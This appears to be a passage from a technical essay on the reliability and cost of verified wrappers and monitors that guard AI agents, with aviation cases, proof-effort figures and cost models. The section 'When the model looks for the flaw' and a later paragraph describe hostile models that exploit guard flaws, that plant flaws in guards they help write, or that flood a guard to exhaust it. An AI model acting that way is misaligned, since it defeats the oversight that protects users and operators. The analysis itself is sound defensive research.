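Here $f_A$ is how often the working component does something dangerous, and $p_1$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a danger. $p_2$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause false alarms, and $f_B$ is how often it would raise them if it had such a flaw. The terms $m_1$ and $m_2$ cover failures of shared parts, such as a sensor that both components use. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the severity of that kind of failure.

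The working component's reliability lowers the rate of missed dangers but not of false alarms, because only the monitor can raise those. Littlewood and Rushby consider $p_1=10^{-3}$ good enough for a useful reduction in missed dangers. If false alarms are harmful, $p_2$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise them.

A monitor's false alarm can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main instruments while the pilots needed them to recover.

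The monitor had followed its rule exactly, so even $p_2=0$ would not have prevented this. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches the event it is meant to detect must be treated as a matter of reliability, because the match is better in some situations than in others. The false alarms of a braking guard that always assumes a wet road also come from an imperfect match, so they must be added to the bound.

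Designers can also go too far in preventing false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer was sending the right commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from arriving. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have exposed the problem much earlier.

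### When the model looks for the flaw

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about conventional software, and neither their proof nor the extension by Zhao and colleagues covers a model that reacts to its guard. Applying the bound to such a model is an inference from the proof, not a published result.

The independence assumption is reasonable for accidental errors. A model that misreads an invoice does so whether or not the guard has a bug in its handling of line breaks. But a model that searches for such bugs might behave well on 99% of demands when the guard is sound, yet exploit a flaw every time there is one. $P(A\text{ fails}\mid B\text{ flawed})$ is then close to 1 instead of $p_A$, and the bound rises to $p_B$.

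Training can have a similar effect without any intention on the model's part. Suppose developers train a model to complete tasks with the guard in place. Breaking the contract never earns a reward unless the guard has a flaw, in which case some violations are rewarded and training makes them more common. The table uses $p_B=10^{-3}$ and assumes, for illustration, that such training raises the model's failure rate behind a flawed guard to 50%.

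| Model | Failure rate if the guard is flawed | Bound per demand | Expected failures in a million demands | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes honest mistakes | 1% | $10^{-5}$ | up to 10 | at most $10^{-3}$ |
| Trained against the guard | 50% | $5\times 10^{-4}$ | up to 500 | at most $10^{-3}$ |
| Seeks out the flaw | nearly 100% | $10^{-3}$ | up to 1,000 | at most $10^{-3}$ |

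The last column stays the same because a perfect guard stops every model. A flaw in the guard does much more harm when the model is hostile, but the model can't create a flaw in a guard it can't change. A hostile model's good record in tests provides no assurance, so all the protection comes from $p_B$.

Developers can avoid training a model against its guard by using a different guard during training. This only partly helps if the agent receives an explanation after each refusal, because it can learn about the guard while it works. The problem is worse if the model helped write its own guard, because it could have introduced a flaw.

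Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could even make the controller safer on its own but the whole car less safe. This could happen if training mainly removes the mistakes that the monitor would have caught. If a controller goes from 100 dangerous mistakes, of which the monitor misses 5, to 20 mistakes, of which it misses 10, the controller has improved but the car has twice as many accidents.

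Quasi-perfection offers little protection against a model that searches for flaws. A guard that misses one input in 100 million is quasi-perfect in ordinary use, but a model that finds this input can submit it every time. Ten million tests would probably not reveal the flaw. Protection against such a model depends on the probability that the guard has no flaw at all, which tests do least to establish.

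### Can anyone estimate $p_B$?

Littlewood and Rushby consider values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component. But they say nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they "really have little idea" what values would emerge in practice. The evidence would include formal proofs, with an allowance for faults in the proof tools and for mistakes or omissions in the formal description.

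A track record alone can't support such low values. To be 95% confident that fewer than one guard in 1,000 is flawed, an assessor would need about 3,000 comparable guards, all known to be free of flaws. Existing records are much smaller and less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues took their 22% from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which only 6 of 27 versions of a program had no failures in extensive tests. Those programs had no proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, which shows that proofs don't make $p_B$ small when much of the surrounding code is unproved. Littlewood and Rushby argue, however, that aircraft software's long record of very rare failures supports low estimates for software developed to the same standards.

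The estimate has to cover the whole wrapper, not only the part with a proof. Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfection" to everything in the design and implementation of a component, which for a wrapper would include complete mediation. A value of $10^{-3}$ might be defensible for a payment guard that is a few lines long, runs on its own machine and holds the only copy of the bank credentials. It would be very hard to defend for a guard that relies on a full operating system, because such a system almost certainly has exploitable flaws.

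A reviewer of the paper by Zhao and colleagues doubted that assessors would commit even to a few simple estimates, because they might face legal consequences if the estimates were wrong. Zhao and colleagues replied that an assessor who can't justify the estimates should refuse to give them. Without those estimates, this method can't support any claim about the system's reliability.

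## What does a wrapper cost to build, run and work with?

A proof makes a flaw in the guard less likely, but until recently experts needed years to produce one. A wrapper also makes the model slower and more expensive to run, and it can make a good model perform worse than it would alone.

### Building the contract and its proof

The best-known figures come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can keep a model out of a guard's memory. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the developers verified 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 12 person-years of engineering, or $350 per line of code, about $3 million in total.

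Short programs can also take a lot of work to verify. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) describes a proof about part of the Zephyr operating system. The work took 26 person-months, though the code was only about 400 lines long. Much of the difficulty came from requests that overlap in time, like the two simultaneous payments that could overspend the company's budget.

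Later changes also take work. When seL4's developers added a faster way for programs to answer each other's requests, the change affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

Proof length seems to grow with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If so, ten independent contracts, each a tenth as long as one large contract, would need only a tenth as much proof in total, because $10\times(1/10)^2=1/10$. But the parts must not be able to interfere with each other, so *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* uses seL4 to isolate them.

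AI agents have made long proofs much easier to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with a file system and support for several processors, and found 11 bugs in it. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) had agents write a small JavaScript engine and prove that no input can crash it, which is hard to prove because the engine generates new machine code while it runs.

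| Software | Who wrote the proof | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 8,700 | 200,000 | 25 person-years, including design and programming |
| Zephyr memory manager | People | 400 | 34,000 | 26 person-months |
| xv6 | AI agents guided by two researchers | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| SafeJIT | AI agents guided by one researcher | 6,500 | 485,000 | 29 days, including programming |

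The projects proved different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. For example, SafeJIT's theorem rules out crashes but not wrong answers. An AI agent also wrote the report on SafeJIT. The xv6 proofs are public, but SafeJIT's weren't when its report appeared, so outsiders couldn't rerun them.

Smaller proofs can be very cheap. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports about $140 in model fees for each of two proofs of about 2,000 lines, or 7 cents per line. The seL4 estimate works out at about $15 per line of proof. But the 7-cent figure excludes the time of the researchers, who needed several rounds of review to check that the formal statements matched the original paper.

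### What people still have to check

Ebner sent the agents 182 prompts. Of these, 68 were some version of "please continue", but others mattered a great deal. On the fifth day, for example, Ebner noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, a method that lets a proof deal with one piece of memory at a time. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof.

The agents had also written the description of Linux that the proof relied on. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found two within minutes. One was that the processor always runs the latest version of the machine code. A real processor may keep running old instructions from its cache until the software clears it, and SafeJIT didn't check whether the clearing had worked. Once the agents corrected the description, the proof failed at the missing check.

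Anyone who relies on the main theorem about xv6 has to trust 4,627 lines of definitions that state what the theorem means and a 21,212-line description of the processor. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were closely involved in the design, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

A specification can be wrong even when there is a standard to copy. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote verified security software, but one specification didn't match the standard for FrodoKEM, an encryption method, so the encoder built from it was defective despite its proof. The paper concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing software to writing and reviewing its specification.

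Models can draft specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes about 28 minutes and $0.62 per program to draft a specification and try to verify the program. It compares this with five months of manual work on software that reads security certificates. The comparison favors the system because it sets an average over test programs against a single real project and leaves out the time people would need to review the drafts.

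Agents also still fail at some larger jobs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 software projects whose specifications were already written. The best agent finished 27, and ten were too hard for every agent tested. The failures were concentrated in rules about how several parts of a program work together. Agents tried to prove each of these rules separately instead of building up a shared set of intermediate results.

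Proving a wrapper as small as the payment guard correct should now take very little compute. Even the PocketFlow proofs took only a few million tokens per run and seconds to check. People do most of the work of building a wrapper, deciding what the contract should require and checking that the written contract requires it.

### Running a checker at every step

The payment guard does one addition and a few comparisons, so it takes negligible time to run. A wrapper that calls a trusted solver at every step can be much slower. Power companies use such solvers for *unit commitment*, which means deciding which generators to run over the coming hours. In one set of tests by Zhou and colleagues, the solver took about 28 seconds per decision, while checking a proposed schedule took less than half a millisecond.

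Their method, certified speculative execution, uses this difference to avoid most of the solver calls. As in their battery example, the verifier cuts the model's draft off before the first step that breaks a constraint. The wrapper then accepts the longest remaining run of $k$ steps that is also cheap enough:

$$g_k+\hat V(s_k)\ \le\ \hat V(s_0)+\tau\,\hat V(s_0)$$

Here $g_k$ is the cost of those steps, $\hat V(s)$ is the estimated cost of completing the schedule from state $s$, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

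Suppose the estimated cost of the whole schedule is 100 and the tolerance is 15%, so the limit is 115. If the first three steps cost 20 and the rest would then cost an estimated 90, the total is 110 and the wrapper can accept them. If the first four steps cost 35 and the rest would then cost an estimated 85, the total is 120, which is over the limit. The wrapper therefore carries out three steps and asks the model for a new draft. If even the first step fails this check, the solver decides that step.

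Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 unit-commitment episodes with Qwen3-8B, a language model not specially trained for the task. The wrapper made 64.3% fewer solver calls, broke no constraints and produced schedules that cost 2.1% more than the solver's own. The average speedup per episode was 2.96, but a few very large speedups raised that average. Total computing time fell by a factor of 2.02, which is the better guide to an operator's savings.

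The number of calls fell by 64.3%, but the time fell by only about half, so the remaining calls must have been slower than average. The model's drafts probably failed most often on the steps that were also hard for the solver.

The language model contributed little to the time savings. With a 4% tolerance, it cut total time by a factor of 1.85, compared with 1.79 for a trivial rule that proposed leaving every generator unchanged. With a 15% tolerance, the factors were 2.02 and 1.79. Most of the savings therefore came from checking several steps at once and skipping the solver, regardless of where the proposals came from.

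Using the model's draft as the solver's starting point, without skipping any calls, slowed the system to 0.91 times its normal speed because it still had to solve every step. Skipping calls saves less time when the solver is fast. On the battery problem, the speedup was 1.63 times, and it rose to 2.67 times when Zhou and colleagues artificially slowed the solver.

A hostile model can cancel the computational savings even when the wrapper blocks every violation. One simulated attacker with full knowledge of the wrapper proposed violations at every step, and the wrapper rejected them and called the solver each time. An operator who must meet deadlines therefore still needs enough computing power to run the solver at every step, even if the wrapper normally calls it rarely.

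### The price of not trusting a good forecast

A wrapper can also make a task more expensive when the model is right. The *ski-rental problem* shows the extra expense exactly. Skis cost 1 per day to rent and 100 to buy, and nobody knows how long the season will last. In hindsight, it is best to buy on the first day if the season lasts at least 100 days, and otherwise to rent throughout.

Without a forecast, a skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, and in that case the best possible cost is 100, so the skier never pays more than twice the best possible cost. No rule can guarantee a better ratio without a forecast or random choices.

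Suppose a model forecasts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it completely pays the optimum whenever the forecast is right. But if the model forecasts a short season and the skier keeps renting for 10,000 days, the skier pays 100 times the optimum, and would pay an even higher multiple in a longer season.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, limit how much the forecast can affect the decision. With their parameter $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 if the model forecasts at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. The possible results are:

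| Forecast | What happens | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | The season lasts at least 100 days | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Short, correct | The season ends before day 100 | The rent | The same | 1 |
| Long, wrong | The season ends on day 50, in the worst case | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, wrong | The season lasts at least 200 days, in the worst case | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

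The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the optimum when the forecast is right and 3 times when it is wrong.

The general trade-off follows from the same cases. Let $b$ be the price of the skis and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. After a long forecast, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$ and pays at most $\lambda b+b$. If the forecast is right, the optimum is $b$, so the ratio is at most

$$\frac{\lambda b+b}{b}=1+\lambda$$

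The forecast does the most damage if the season ends on the day the skier buys. The optimum is then only $\lambda b$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda b+b}{\lambda b}=1+\frac1\lambda$$

If the forecast is for a short season, the skier buys on day $b/\lambda$. If the season lasts that long, the skier pays at most $b/\lambda+b$ and the optimum is $b$, so the ratio is again at most $1+1/\lambda$. If the season ends before then, the ratio is lower.

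With $\lambda=0.1$, a right forecast costs at most 1.1 times the optimum, but a wrong one can cost 11 times. With $\lambda=1$, the skier ignores the forecast, and both limits are 2. If forecasts are wrong with probability $q$, the average of the two limits is below 2 when

$$q<\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is one forecast in three for $\lambda=0.5$ but only one in eleven for $\lambda=0.1$, so a skier who wants to gain more from good forecasts needs a more reliable forecaster. The limits hold however often the model is wrong.

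Choosing the buying day partly at random gives a better trade-off. For $\lambda=0.5$, the limits on the average cost are about 1.27 and 2.61 times the optimum. An earlier version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues implied 2.58 instead of 2.61, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeated the wrong formula. The difference is small, but a contract based on a published proof can contain the same kind of error if nobody has checked the proof by machine.

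Most wrappers have no such formula. The tasks that guarded agents failed to complete are a similar loss, but designers can measure this loss only by running the agents.

### When does a contract repay its cost?

Deploying a model without a wrapper requires little building, but much of the work recurs with every new model. Evaluators have to repeat their tests, and someone has to monitor the model and deal with the damage it does. With a wrapper, the contract's proof carries over to the new model, but someone still has to test how useful the wrapped model is and try again to find ways around the guard.

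Let $F$ be the cost of building the contract and its guard. Let $D$ be the cost of deploying one version of the model directly and $W$ the cost of running one version inside the wrapper. If $D$ is greater than $W$, the contract has repaid its cost after

$$n=\frac{F}{D-W}$$

versions. Suppose the payment guard costs $60,000 to build and review, and the other costs are as follows. The figures are invented to show the calculation.

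| Cost per model version | Direct | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| Looking for ways around the guard | – | $5,000 |
| Monitoring | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Incidents | $4,000 | $500 |
| False alarms and delays | – | $4,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $15,000 |

The wrapper saves $10,000 per version, so it repays its cost after six versions. If the company changes models every three months, this takes a year and a half.

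The cost of incidents is the hardest to estimate. After 3,000 test payments without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000, which still allows about 20 bad payments among the 20,000 that each version might handle. If those payments cost $54,000 instead of $4,000, and the guard would have stopped the additional losses, the contract repays its cost with the first version. If the losses come from fake invoices by approved suppliers, the guard prevents few of them and the calculation hardly changes.

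Several wrappers can also share the expensive parts. A $3 million verified kernel is far too expensive for one payment guard, but it adds only $3,000 to the cost of each guard if 1,000 guards share it.

Frequent changes to the contract can cancel all these savings. If the company had to spend another $10,000 revising and reviewing the contract for each new model, the wrapper in the table would never repay its cost. Cheaper proofs help, but people still have to review every new rule. A spending limit may need no new logic for years, whereas a shop's refund rules may change with every sale.
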